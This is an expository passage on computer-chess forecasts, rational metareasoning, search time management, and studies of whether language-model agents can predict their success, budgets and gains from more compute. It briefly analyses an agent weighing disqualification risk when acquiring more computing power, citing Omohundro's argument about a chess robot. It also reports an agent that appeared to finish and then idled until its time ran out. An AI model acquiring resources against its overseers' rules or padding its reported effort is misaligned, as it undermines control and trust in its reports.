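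Between the two matches, Deep Blue's performance rose from 120 points below Kasparov to 60 points above him. Each match had only six games, so chance could account for much of the change, and the matches can't show how much came from better evaluation. They support a limited version of each side's argument. Speed was necessary, because no earlier machine had come close to Kasparov in a match. But speed added less strength than the 1990 curve implied, and the team that had relied on speed most turned to chess knowledge when it needed to win.

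### Predicting the year

*Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion from March 1993, collects several predictions of when a computer would beat the world chess champion. In 1986 Levy extrapolated from the ratings of chess programs between 1967 and 1985 and arrived at 1994. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 computer scientists and strong players gave their own estimates. Some of these appear below with other dated forecasts, including a 1958 prediction recalled in the foreword to a 1990 book on computer chess.

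| Made in | Forecast | Predicted year | Compared with 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Early AI researchers | by 1968 | 29 years early |
| 1981 | Thompson, as reported by mclure | 2006–2011 | 9–14 years late |
| 1986 | Levy, extending past ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Middle of the 43 estimates | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| 1989 | Average of the 43, leaving out "never" | 2005 | 8 years late |
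| 1989 | Levy's own estimate | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu and colleagues | perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt, author of Cray Blitz | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

Levy's graph was far more accurate than the opinion he gave three years later. It combined hardware and software progress into one trend, so Levy didn't have to estimate how much each contributed. The trend held because both kept improving at roughly the old pace, helped by IBM's decision to pay for a machine that no chess program would otherwise have had. Ratings can keep rising at the same yearly rate even while each doubling of computing power adds less, if the doublings come faster or the programs improve.

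Hyatt's forecast became less accurate with experience. In 1989 Hyatt had forecast the year 2000, but then spent years on the problem of judging whether a lone advanced pawn is an asset or a burden. A person could usually tell, but Cray Blitz could not search deeply enough to find out. Hyatt doubted, correctly, that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies. Hyatt also concluded that programs already searched deeply enough and that the missing knowledge would take decades. Hsu's team reached a similar diagnosis after losing in 1996, but added enough knowledge to win within fifteen months.

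Thompson's view changed in the opposite direction. In the book's preface, Thompson (1990) called victory over the champion "in sight", less than nine years after reportedly expecting it to take a generation. By then Deep Thought had beaten grandmasters, which removed some of the uncertainty.

Some of these errors depend on what counts as success. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a five-minute game in 1977, but did not do so at normal tournament speed until 1988. One participant in the 1993 discussion, Don Wedding, predicted that a computer would beat the champion in a single game in 1996 and in a match in 2020. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in February 1996, as Wedding predicted, but won a match in 1997, 23 years earlier than he predicted. The discussion's organiser, Jay Whitley, took the original question to mean that a computer would be demonstrably superior to the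 champion. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that the 1997 win did not establish this, and puts the year when the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating at 2006. By that standard, the average answer from 1989 was a year early, and Thompson's range from 1981 included the right year.

The forecasts of depth were more successful because they needed a shorter extrapolation and fewer other predictions. Thompson had to extend Belle's measurements by only four or five plies, and the target was the known strength of human champions. To forecast the year, one also had to predict chip speeds, parallel efficiency, IBM's spending and the progress of chess knowledge. The forecast of a 3,400 rating assumed that the curve would hold for ten doublings and continue far above any player who could have tested it. An agent deciding whether to accept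 more computing power already knows how much it would get and when, so it avoids most of the errors that spoiled the dates. But it can still make the mistake behind the 3,400 forecast if it assumes that its past gain per doubling will continue far beyond the range it has measured.

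## How can an agent estimate what more thinking would gain it?

To decide whether to keep searching the current position, a program has to predict how much more search will help there, which it can't do from a rating curve. Predicting the benefit of its own search is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search in this way. He also distinguished two kinds of rationality, one that ignores the time and effort of thinking and one that takes them into account. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first published in 1987) applied the second kind to reasoning systems in general, which have to weigh the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory,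 rational metareasoning, for game programs. It treats each computation as an action that uses resources and is worth taking only if it is likely to improve a decision.

### The value of a computation

Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. Move A has a known expected score of 0.50, and the program estimates move B's at 0.45. If it stops now, it will play A. Searching B further will change that choice only if B's new estimate is above 0.50. If the new estimate is 0.60, the program switches to B and gains 0.10. If it is 0.48 or 0.20, the program still plays A and gains nothing.

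The program doesn't know the new estimate, x, before it searches. But if it can say how likely each value is, with a probability density p(x), it can calculate the expected gain:

G = ∫ (x − a) p(x) dx, for x from a upwards

Here a is the value of move A. The 1990 paper *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) used this formula to decide which positions an Othello program should examine. The value of the computation is G minus the cost of the search.

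Now suppose that the new estimate follows a normal distribution, centred on the present estimate of 0.45, with standard deviation s. Let d be the gap between the moves, which is 0.05, and write the new estimate as a − d + sz, where z is a standard normal variable. The program switches to B when z is greater than d/s, and then gains sz − d. Averaging this gain over all values of z above d/s gives

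G = s·φ(d/s) − d·Φ(−d/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(−d/s) is the probability that the program will switch.

| Standard deviation s | Chance of switching to B | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.00004 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.057 |

The expected gain depends heavily on s. Doubling s from 0.1 to 0.2 almost triples the gain, and halving s to 0.05 cuts the gain by about four fifths. If the search uses clock time worth 0.03 points, the program should search when s is 0.2 and play A immediately when s is 0.1.

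The formula can't supply s, so the program has to learn it from experience. Russell's program used statistics from Othello on how position values change as the search deepens. A chess program could search thousands of positions for one second each, extend each search to ten seconds, and record how much its estimates changed. It would need separate records for different kinds of position, because estimates change little when nothing is under attack and a lot when several captures are possible.

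Even rough statistics can save a lot of computation. Russell's program repeatedly chose the search step with the highest expected net value and stopped when no step's expected net value was positive. It skipped every position that could not affect the choice of move. It won six of eight games against a conventional program that used the same evaluation and searched six plies deep. It examined about 76,000 positions, compared with its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to luck.

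### Expecting a better decision without expecting a better move

An agent with coherent beliefs expects its estimate of any move to stay the same, on average, after a search. If the program expected a search to raise its estimate of B, it should raise the estimate now. It may therefore seem contradictory for the program to expect a gain from searching B.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, make the same point with a medical case. A 75-year-old patient suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer must advise whether to use a mechanical ventilator. Using one unnecessarily may mean a long and dangerous hospital stay, while failing to use one when it is needed may lead to cardiac arrest. The computer could calculate the exact probability of respiratory failure, but this would take time. Until it finishes, it has a range of possible values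 for that probability, some more likely than others. If it has to advise immediately, it should act on their average.

The average stays the same, but the decision can still improve because the program can choose its move after seeing the search result. Suppose that further search will change its estimate for move B to either 0.35 or 0.55, with equal probability, so the average is still 0.45. If the result is 0.35, the program plays A and scores 0.50, and if it is 0.55, the program plays B. Its expected score is therefore 0.525, compared with 0.50 if it doesn't search. The program can predict that searching will improve its choice by 0.025 on average, even though it can't predict which move it will prefer afterward.

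Searching A can also help, since A might turn out to be worse than B. If B's value were certain and the change in A's estimate had a standard deviation of s, the expected gain would be the same as in the table.

Horvitz and colleagues also define the value of perfect computation, which is what the agent would gain from having the finished answer immediately and without penalty. This is an upper limit on the gain from any partial search. Suppose that B is really either a certain win or a certain loss, and the program gives it a 45% chance of being a win. Perfect computation would then gain 0.5 points 45% of the time, or 0.225 on average. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that an agent that chooses its computations optimally will perform, on average, no more of them than this limit divided by the penalty for each one. If the penalty is 0.001 points, the program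 should expect to perform at most 225 computations. It may need many more in a particular position, because the evidence can stay balanced for a long time.

### Computations that pay only in combination

To calculate the value of a search step exactly, an agent would have to consider everything it might compute afterwards. Most programs avoid this by assuming that each step will be their last. This one-step assumption makes the calculation easy, but it leads programs to assign no value to computations that are useful only together.

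Suppose move A is worth 0.55, and the opponent has two replies to move B. Each reply is equally likely to leave the program with an expected score of 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the other. The opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program, so B is worth 0.9 only if both replies lead to 0.9. The probability of that is one quarter, so B is currently worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30.

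If the program checks one reply and the result is good, B's estimate rises to 0.50, which is still below A's 0.55. Under the one-step assumption, the check therefore has no value and the program plays A. But if the program checks both replies, it has a one in four chance of finding that B is worth 0.9, which is 0.35 better than A. The expected gain from both checks is 0.0875, so the program should do them if the computing time they take is worth less than that.

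Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, used the one-step assumption in an Othello program even though they considered it "untenable in general". The program still soundly beat a conventional search with the same evaluation function while examining far fewer positions. Hay and colleagues later proved that the one-step rule never continues computing when the best possible rule would stop, but it often stops too early. They proposed a rule that considers any number of computations about one move at a time. In the example above, this rule would check both replies, but it can still miss a benefit that requires searching several moves.

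The one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues tested what happens when this condition fails. Their program had to predict one of two outcomes, and could first gather up to 29 pieces of unreliable evidence, with a penalty for each. Once a few pieces favor the same outcome, one more can't change the prediction, but several more might.

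The true value of a computation normally lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. Callaway and colleagues' program learned from practice how to weight these two limits. It scored 6.8% to 35.8% higher than the one-step rule whenever the best strategy needed more than one piece of evidence, and at most 5.2% below that best strategy. An agent can therefore learn a good stopping rule without solving the full problem, if it can practise on many similar decisions.

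### Performance profiles and stopping rules

An agent can record how good its answers usually are after different amounts of time, instead of valuing each search step separately. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied such records, now called performance profiles, in the late 1980s. They are most useful for anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and improve it as they run. Monte Carlo tree search is one such algorithm, because a program can stop after any pass and play its preferred move. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways of controlling systems that combine several anytime algorithms and have to divide time among them.

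Given a profile and a cost of delay, finding the best time to stop is straightforward. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, considered an algorithm whose answer has quality 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, where k is the rate of improvement. If each second of delay costs c, the net value is

1 − e^(−kt) − ct

The agent should stop when one more second would improve the answer by exactly as much as the delay costs. This happens when k·e^(−kt) = c, so the best thinking time is

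t = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the agent should think for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. If the penalty for delay doubles to c = 0.08, the best thinking time falls by about three quarters, to 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein point out in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* that making a performance profile often requires solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and that developers must start again if they change the algorithm, the type of problem or the system. Because the profile is an average over those problems, it may also fit a particular problem badly. Svegliato and colleagues therefore had their program predict its progress while it worked on each problem. About every tenth of a second, the program fitted a curve to the quality of its answers so far and extended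 the curve to estimate how good later answers would be.

They tested the method on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Each list had 50 to 90 cities. The table shows how much of the best achievable value each method lost, where value falls as more time is used. The methods with a profile made in advance come from earlier work by Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein.

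| Source of the prediction | Loss when the rule looks only one step ahead | Loss when the rule looks further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the present problem | 14–37% | 1.1–1.6% |
| Profile made in advance | 34–57% | 1.8–3.7% |

How many steps ahead the prediction covered mattered much more than where it came from. An algorithm often makes no progress for a while before it finds an improvement, so a stopping rule that uses only a prediction for the next step tends to stop the algorithm before it improves.

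### Dividing up the clock

In tournament games, a program usually has a fixed amount of time for all its moves, so thinking longer about one move leaves less time for later ones. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2015) traces the study of this problem to Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz. Hyatt observed that chess grandmasters play familiar openings quickly, think longest just after leaving them, and then speed up towards the end of the game. He suggested that a program should also search longer when its search shows that its preferred move loses material.

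Huang, Coulom and Lin measured the effect of several such rules in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*. Their program Erica had 40 seconds for a whole game on the full-sized board. They tested it in matches of 500 games against GNU Go, an older program with no time limit.

| How Erica divided its time | Time used per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| One twentieth of the remaining time on each move | 36.5 seconds | 13.4% |
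| One eightieth of the remaining time on each move | 27.2 seconds | 43.2% |
| The same, but with less time for the opening | 21.2 seconds | 47.4% |
| Also searching longer when the results disagree | 25.1 seconds | 54.6% |
| Also searching longer when behind | 27.5 seconds | 60.0% |

The Go program Erica played worst when it used the most time, because it spent most of that time on the opening and had little left for the fights that decided the game. When the move it had searched most was not the one with the best score, more search might change its choice, so Erica extended the search by half.

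The best rule raised the winning rate from 43.2% to 60% in almost the same time, a gain of about 118 rating points. In a separate test, doubling the number of simulated games per move from 500 to 1,000 gained about 155 points. Better time management therefore helped roughly as much as 1.7 times the computing power would have. If an agent divides its time badly, improving its time management may be cheaper than buying a larger machine.

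A program can also save time by stopping when more search cannot change its move. Baier and Winands had their program compare the two moves it had searched most. Suppose the program plans 10,000 passes and will play the move that gets the most. After 7,000 passes, the leading move has 4,500 and the next has 1,400. The 3,000 remaining passes can't close a gap of 3,100, so the program can stop. It can stop even earlier if it assumes that only some of the remaining passes will go to the second move. This rule was the most effective they tested in Go, Connect Four, Breakthrough, Othello and Catch the Lion.

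Hay and colleagues stopped the search when their estimate of the value of another simulated game fell below a fixed threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. On a small Go board, their program won up to 64% of games against the standard method with the same allowance of simulations, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Some of the gain came from stopping early, and some from using the estimates to decide which moves to simulate. The gain was largest with a moderate allowance, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few simulations, and the saved simulations added little when the allowance was very large.

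### The cost of deciding how long to think

An agent that spends time on metareasoning has less time for the problem itself. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover planning its next move as a sandstorm approaches. The longer the rover plans, the better its plan will be, but the closer the storm will get. To choose the best moment to stop, it would need to know how each further step of computation will change its plan. In general, it may be able to learn this only by completing the plan, when it is too late to stop early.

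The rover also has to decide how long to spend on this decision, then how long to spend deciding that, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is impractical, and use a quick approximation that looks only one step ahead. Their planner repeats the estimate as it goes, which partly makes up for this limit.

In practice, a rule that takes little computation is enough to end the regress. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for calculating the best thinking time, compared with 9.16 seconds for the thinking itself. Baier and Winands' program only has to compare two numbers it already stores.

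Longer metareasoning can be worthwhile if it improves the method as well as the stopping time. Suppose the agent in Horvitz and Breese's example could double its rate of improvement by spending one second choosing a better algorithm. Even after subtracting 0.04 for that second, the net value would rise from 0.23 to about 0.44.

### Predicting a stronger player

A program can use these methods to forecast a gain without knowing what its search will find. Similarly, a club player watching a grandmaster play a beginner can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be almost certain who will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't write realistic characters much more intelligent than themselves.

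If a program could predict every move its stronger version would play, it could play those moves now and would gain nothing from a larger machine. So it can gain only if it can't predict some of those moves. In the worked example, the program's expected gain is 0.020 because it can't predict whether it will end up playing A or B.

But the club player's confidence comes from evidence about results, such as the grandmaster's rating, and a program considering a larger machine has no results from its stronger version. Unlike the spectator, though, the program can run itself at different speeds. It can limit itself to a tenth of its normal search, forecast how much the full search will gain, and then play the games to check. If it repeats this over many positions, it will learn how accurate its forecasts are within the range it can already reach. It still has to assume that the next tenfold increase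 will resemble the last one, which was the assumption behind the 3,400 forecast for Deep Blue's design.

The prediction also depends on the opponent. KataGo is strong against ordinary players, but it lost to an attacker that exploited one blind spot. A program that considers only that a stronger version of itself will win more often may be right on average but wrong about its next opponent.

The forecast also depends on how the program becomes stronger. A program that only searches longer still evaluates positions the same way and has the same goal. Retraining may change how it evaluates positions and, in tasks where the goal is less clear than winning a game, may also change the goal it pursues. A forecast of success must assume a particular goal, just as a spectator who predicts a grandmaster's victory must assume that the grandmaster wants to win.

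### When more computing power is worth buying

A larger machine is worth buying if the improvement in all the decisions it will affect is worth more than everything it costs. For a program that plays n games and values each point at v, the rule is to buy if

n × v × (increase in expected score per game) > price + running costs + losses from delay + expected losses from risk

Suppose a program will play 200 games, earns $100 for each point it scores, and can get a machine that would raise its rating by 220. Against opponents at its current rating, the machine would add 0.28 points per game, so it is worth 200 × $100 × 0.28 = $5,600. Against opponents rated 800 lower, the program already scores 99% of the available points, so the machine is worth about $140.

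An agent can use an anytime algorithm's profile to calculate the value of extra speed. The table extends Horvitz and Breese's example to faster machines, assuming that a machine twice as fast does the same work in half the time. Each second of delay still lowers the net value by 0.04.

| Speed | Best thinking time | Net value | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 seconds | 0.23 | |
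| 2 | 8.0 seconds | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 5.8 seconds | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 3.7 seconds | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The agent uses part of the extra speed to produce better answers and part to produce them sooner. A forecast that assumed a fixed thinking time would leave out the time saved.

If extra computation is free, takes no time and has no side effects, a coherent agent can't expect to lose by it. Suppose the agent now prefers move A. The average of its possible new estimates for A equals its present estimate, so if it always played A after the computation, its expected score would stay the same. Switching whenever another move has a higher new estimate can only raise that expected score or leave it unchanged. In 1967, Good published a proof of the same result for free evidence. In Callaway and colleagues' calculations for a choice between three actions, the expected gain rose steadily with the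 number of computations and levelled off at the value of perfect information.

This result depends on the agent interpreting its search correctly. Suppose move B is worth exactly 0.45, but the program's search adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the program trusts the new estimates, it will switch to B 31% of the time and lose 0.05 points each time, an average loss of about 0.015. Yet it would have forecast a gain of 0.020, because its past estimates moved with s = 0.1. A coherent agent would recognise the changes as noise and ignore them. Deeper minimax search in Pearl's game does similar harm, because it makes errors worse and the program still trusts the result. An agent should therefore check its forecasts against actual results as well as against changes in its own estimates.

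Delay can also reduce the gain. If the chess program has to forfeit 20 of its 200 games while it moves to the new machine, it loses about $1,000 in expected winnings, and the machine helps in only 180 games. The machine's value falls from $5,600 to about $4,000.

How much risk an agent should take for more computing power depends on how much it already has to lose. Suppose the machine is free, but the organisers might disqualify the program for using it and withhold all its winnings. Against equal opponents, the program would win an average of $10,000 without the machine and $15,600 with it. If its only goal is to maximise its average winnings, it should take the machine unless the risk of disqualification is above 36%. Against much weaker opponents, it would average about $19,800 without the machine and $19,940 with it, so it should refuse if the risk is above 0.7%. More computing power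 would be useful in both cases, as Omohundro argued for the chess-playing robot, but in the second the program has almost no reason to take a risk for it.

### What happens when the estimate is wrong

An agent that overestimates the value of thinking searches too long and buys too much computing power. In the first example, suppose the program must give up 0.03 points to search, and it estimates s at 0.2 when s is really 0.1. It searches, gains only 0.020 points, and ends up 0.010 points worse off. Erica did something similar when it spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. An agent that overestimates what a larger machine will gain it may also pay a high price or take a serious risk for very little benefit.

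If the program instead estimates s at 0.1 when it is really 0.2, it plays immediately and misses a net gain of 0.027. An agent that underestimates the value of computation moves too soon and doesn't buy machines that would have paid for themselves. The one-step assumption causes the same error in purchases. A program that still plays large-board Hex at random may find no benefit in any single extra unit of training, although several thousand units together would start to improve its play.

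Underestimates are also harder to correct than overestimates. If a program buys a machine and doesn't improve, its results will reveal the overestimate. But if it never searches longer, it gets no evidence that longer searches would have helped, so it can keep making the same mistake indefinitely.

Both errors do less harm if the agent can test before it commits. Suppose a machine costs $3,000 and is equally likely to gain the program $5,600 or nothing. The average gain is $2,800, so a program that considers only whether to buy the machine outright should refuse it. But if the program can first rent the machine for $100 and find out whether it helps, it has an even chance of going on to make a profit of $2,600. The trial is worth $1,300 on average, or $1,200 after the rent.

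## Do current language-model agents know what more compute would do for them?

Language-model agents can use extra computing power to reason longer before answering, take more steps with software tools, or attempt a task several times and keep the best result. Researchers measure this run-time compute in tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes), steps, attempts or minutes. They can also ask a language model what it expects to achieve, which they can't do with a chess program.

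They have asked for four kinds of prediction, which are easy to confuse.

| What the agent predicts | Example |
|---|---|
| Success | How likely am I to fix this bug? |
| Resources | How many tokens will it take me? |
| Extra success from a larger budget | How much likelier would I be to fix it with twice as many tokens? |
| The result of a training experiment | Would this change to the training method produce a better model? |

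An agent deciding whether to get more computing power for a task needs to predict how much it would raise the chance of success, and an accurate estimate of its current chance isn't enough to tell. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of fixing each of two bugs. It tends to fail on the first through random slips, so ten independent attempts would raise its chance to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The second involves an obscure file format, which the agent has a 20% chance of knowing, so ten attempts would still leave its chance at 20%. The agent could correctly estimate its chance at 20% for both bugs without knowing which one more attempts would help with.

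### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how confident they were that they could solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at giving higher estimates to tasks they solved than to tasks they failed. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models improved.

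A second experiment penalized overconfidence. Each model received 512 sequences of nine work contracts, one contract at a time. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. On average, a model that accepted everything would therefore break even, while one that predicted its success perfectly would earn $4.50 per sequence.

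GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, and its profits rose. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half of the contracts it was offered. Its ability to tell the tasks apart did not improve, but declining half the contracts at random would have earned nothing, so the profit must have come from differences between tasks it could already detect.

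The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates. A model that estimates its chance of success at 80% expects to earn 60 cents from a contract, so it should accept, even if its real chance is 50% and the contract is worth nothing on average. Several models were also risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence led them to decline many more contracts. If agents treat computing power the same way, better forecasts alone would improve many of their decisions about buying it.

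The third experiment used 499 software bugs that took many steps to fix. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per bug and estimated their chance of success after each one. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each bug. Their confidence rose even on bugs they failed to fix, though more slowly than on bugs they fixed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

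Newer models also overestimate their success, by varying amounts. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested three models on command-line tasks. On the easier of two test sets, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

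### Predicting how much a task will take

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied budget forecasts. They recorded five models working without a budget limit, then replayed each run up to every intermediate step. At each step, they asked the same model either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to say that the task had become impossible. The tasks were to solve box-pushing puzzles called Sokoban, answer questions that required several searches, fix software bugs, and manage a simulated warehouse with limited money, time and space.

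On all four kinds of task, each of the five models underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their estimates fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

These late warnings still had some value. Ending a run as soon as the model declared it impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

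Training improved the yes-or-no judgement more than the ranges. Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly judged whether a Sokoban puzzle was still feasible 25.5% of the time, compared with about 90% afterwards. Its ranges contained the number of tokens it still needed 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. The 47% that Lin and colleagues describe as a cap applies only to Sokoban with ranges of moderate width. Trained on the other tasks, the same model reached 56.7% for search questions and 78.5% for warehouse costs. Wider ranges contain the true value more often but are less useful. In a puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens, ranges 1,000 tokens wide contained the true value more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

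The newest agents make the opposite error when they predict time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents in separate runs without a limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
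| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

The two results are compatible. *BAGEN* tested an earlier generation of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, on mostly different tasks. The units also differ, and minutes depend on how fast the servers run as well as on how much work the agent does. Suppose a task needs 30,000 tokens and the agent expects to use 20,000. If it assumes it writes 30 tokens a second, it will forecast about 11 minutes. If it actually writes 100 a second, it will finish in 5. It will have underestimated the work by a third and overestimated the time by a factor of more than two. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that assumptions about speed may influence the forecasts, but their experiments can't confirm it.

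Sol's bias would be fairly easy to correct, because its forecasts were about three times too high for both short and long tasks. Dividing them by three would remove the average error, though some forecasts would still be too high and others too low.

### How much does extra time achieve?

*AgentTime* also tested whether the agents did better with more time. Each agent worked on every task in three separate runs and was told how long to keep working in each. The longest period was typically 16 times the shortest.

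Depending on the agent, the longest request scored higher than the shortest on only 23–25% of tasks and the same on 62–64%. Astra scored higher on 23% and the same on 64%, so it scored lower on about 13%. Each run took place only once, and if the lower scores were bad luck, a similar number of the higher ones were probably good luck. That would leave real improvement on only about one task in ten.

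The agents did not always use the time they had. When asked to work 16 times as long, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long, so its scores are little evidence of how much a larger budget would help. Astra worked 12 times as long, but in 14 of 158 runs with usable records it appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up. In another 74 it rechecked earlier work. Extra time made a large difference on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

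An agent could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its past runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents scored higher in runs where they used more computation. The rank correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs when runs were compared only with others by the same agent and model. But an agent may keep going because its work is going well, in which case the extra computation did not cause the higher score. If the agent concluded from such records that longer runs produce better results, it would overestimate how much a larger budget could help in the runs that failed.

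The benefit also varies by type of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results substantially in difficult mathematics and cybersecurity but much less in two software engineering tests.

### Predicting the gain from another attempt

Repeated attempts are the simplest case, because the extra success follows from the chance of success if the attempts are independent and something reliable checks the answers. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. One more attempt therefore adds

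p(1 − p)^k

to its overall chance of success.

| Chance of success per attempt | Added by the second attempt | Added by the tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 points | almost nothing |
| 50% | 25 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 9 points | 3.9 points |
| 1% | 1 point | 0.9 points |

An agent that is overconfident about succeeding can underestimate or overestimate the gain from a second attempt. If its real chance is 50% and it estimates 80%, it will expect a second attempt to add 16 percentage points when it would actually add 25, so it may stop too soon. If its real chance is 10% and it estimates 50%, it will expect a gain of 25 points when the real gain is 9. Overconfidence therefore doesn't necessarily lead an agent to seek more computing power.

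In practice, extra attempts help less than the formula suggests when an agent has to check its own work. In the command-line tests by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B solved 42% of the easier tasks in a single attempt and 85% at least once in 32 attempts. With a 42% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them in 32 attempts, so its chance on some tasks must have been close to zero. When the model had to choose the best of its 32 attempts itself, it was right on only 54% of tasks, compared with 65% when GLM-5.2 chose. Choosing for itself, Qwen3.5-9B therefore gained only 12 of a possible 43 percentage points, and a good forecast would have had to account for its weak judgement.

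Developers can train a model to predict whether another attempt will help. Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024), in *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, collected pairs of answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to the same question and used a separate scoring model to judge which was better. The two answers were about equally good roughly 40% of the time, so a second answer would be clearly better than the first only about 30% of the time. They then trained Llama to predict whether starting over would produce a better answer.

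The model tried again only when it predicted an improvement, and with an average of 1.2 attempts it obtained 74% of the benefit of 16. It directly predicted the benefit of more computation, but only for a single restart, and it didn't predict the size of the improvement. It also needed about 30,000 comparisons of its own answers to learn to make this prediction.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into training without asking for a forecast. They rewarded each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for length:

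reward = log(probability with reasoning) − log(probability without reasoning) − γ log(number of tokens)

They set γ to 0.1. With natural logarithms, the reward for 100 tokens of reasoning that raise the probability from 30% to 90% is 1.10 − 0.46 = 0.64. If the same amount of reasoning raises the probability only from 90% to 95%, the reward is −0.41.

The models were trained on the highest-reward piece of reasoning out of four generated for each question. They used 20–37% fewer tokens than two other methods, with similar accuracy. The saving alone does not show that the models could predict when reasoning would help, since they may have learned only to write more concisely. They wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, but so did the comparison models.

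### Dividing a budget between tasks

A direct test would be to ask an agent how much a stated increase in its budget would help, and then provide the increase. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven models exams in which 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions shared one token budget. The models could see how many points each question was worth and answer in any order. To score well, a model had to judge where further reasoning would earn the most points.

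The researchers also gave each model every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens. If the model answered correctly, they calculated a value per token by dividing the question's points by the number of tokens it had used. If it failed, they counted the question's value as zero.

In ten-question exams, the models' choices of which questions to work on overlapped by 59% with the choices that offered the most value per token, the same as if they had chosen at random. They mostly worked through the questions in order, and they used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed even with the large separate budget. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, scores were 16 to 19 points lower than when the easiest came first.

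Telling the models to plan ahead led most of them to attempt more questions, but not to favour the valuable ones. Every model scored lower on 20-question exams than when it received the questions one at a time, each with an equal share of the tokens. The average difference was five points. Part of it may have arisen because the other questions in an exam distracted the models, which couldn't happen when they saw each question alone.

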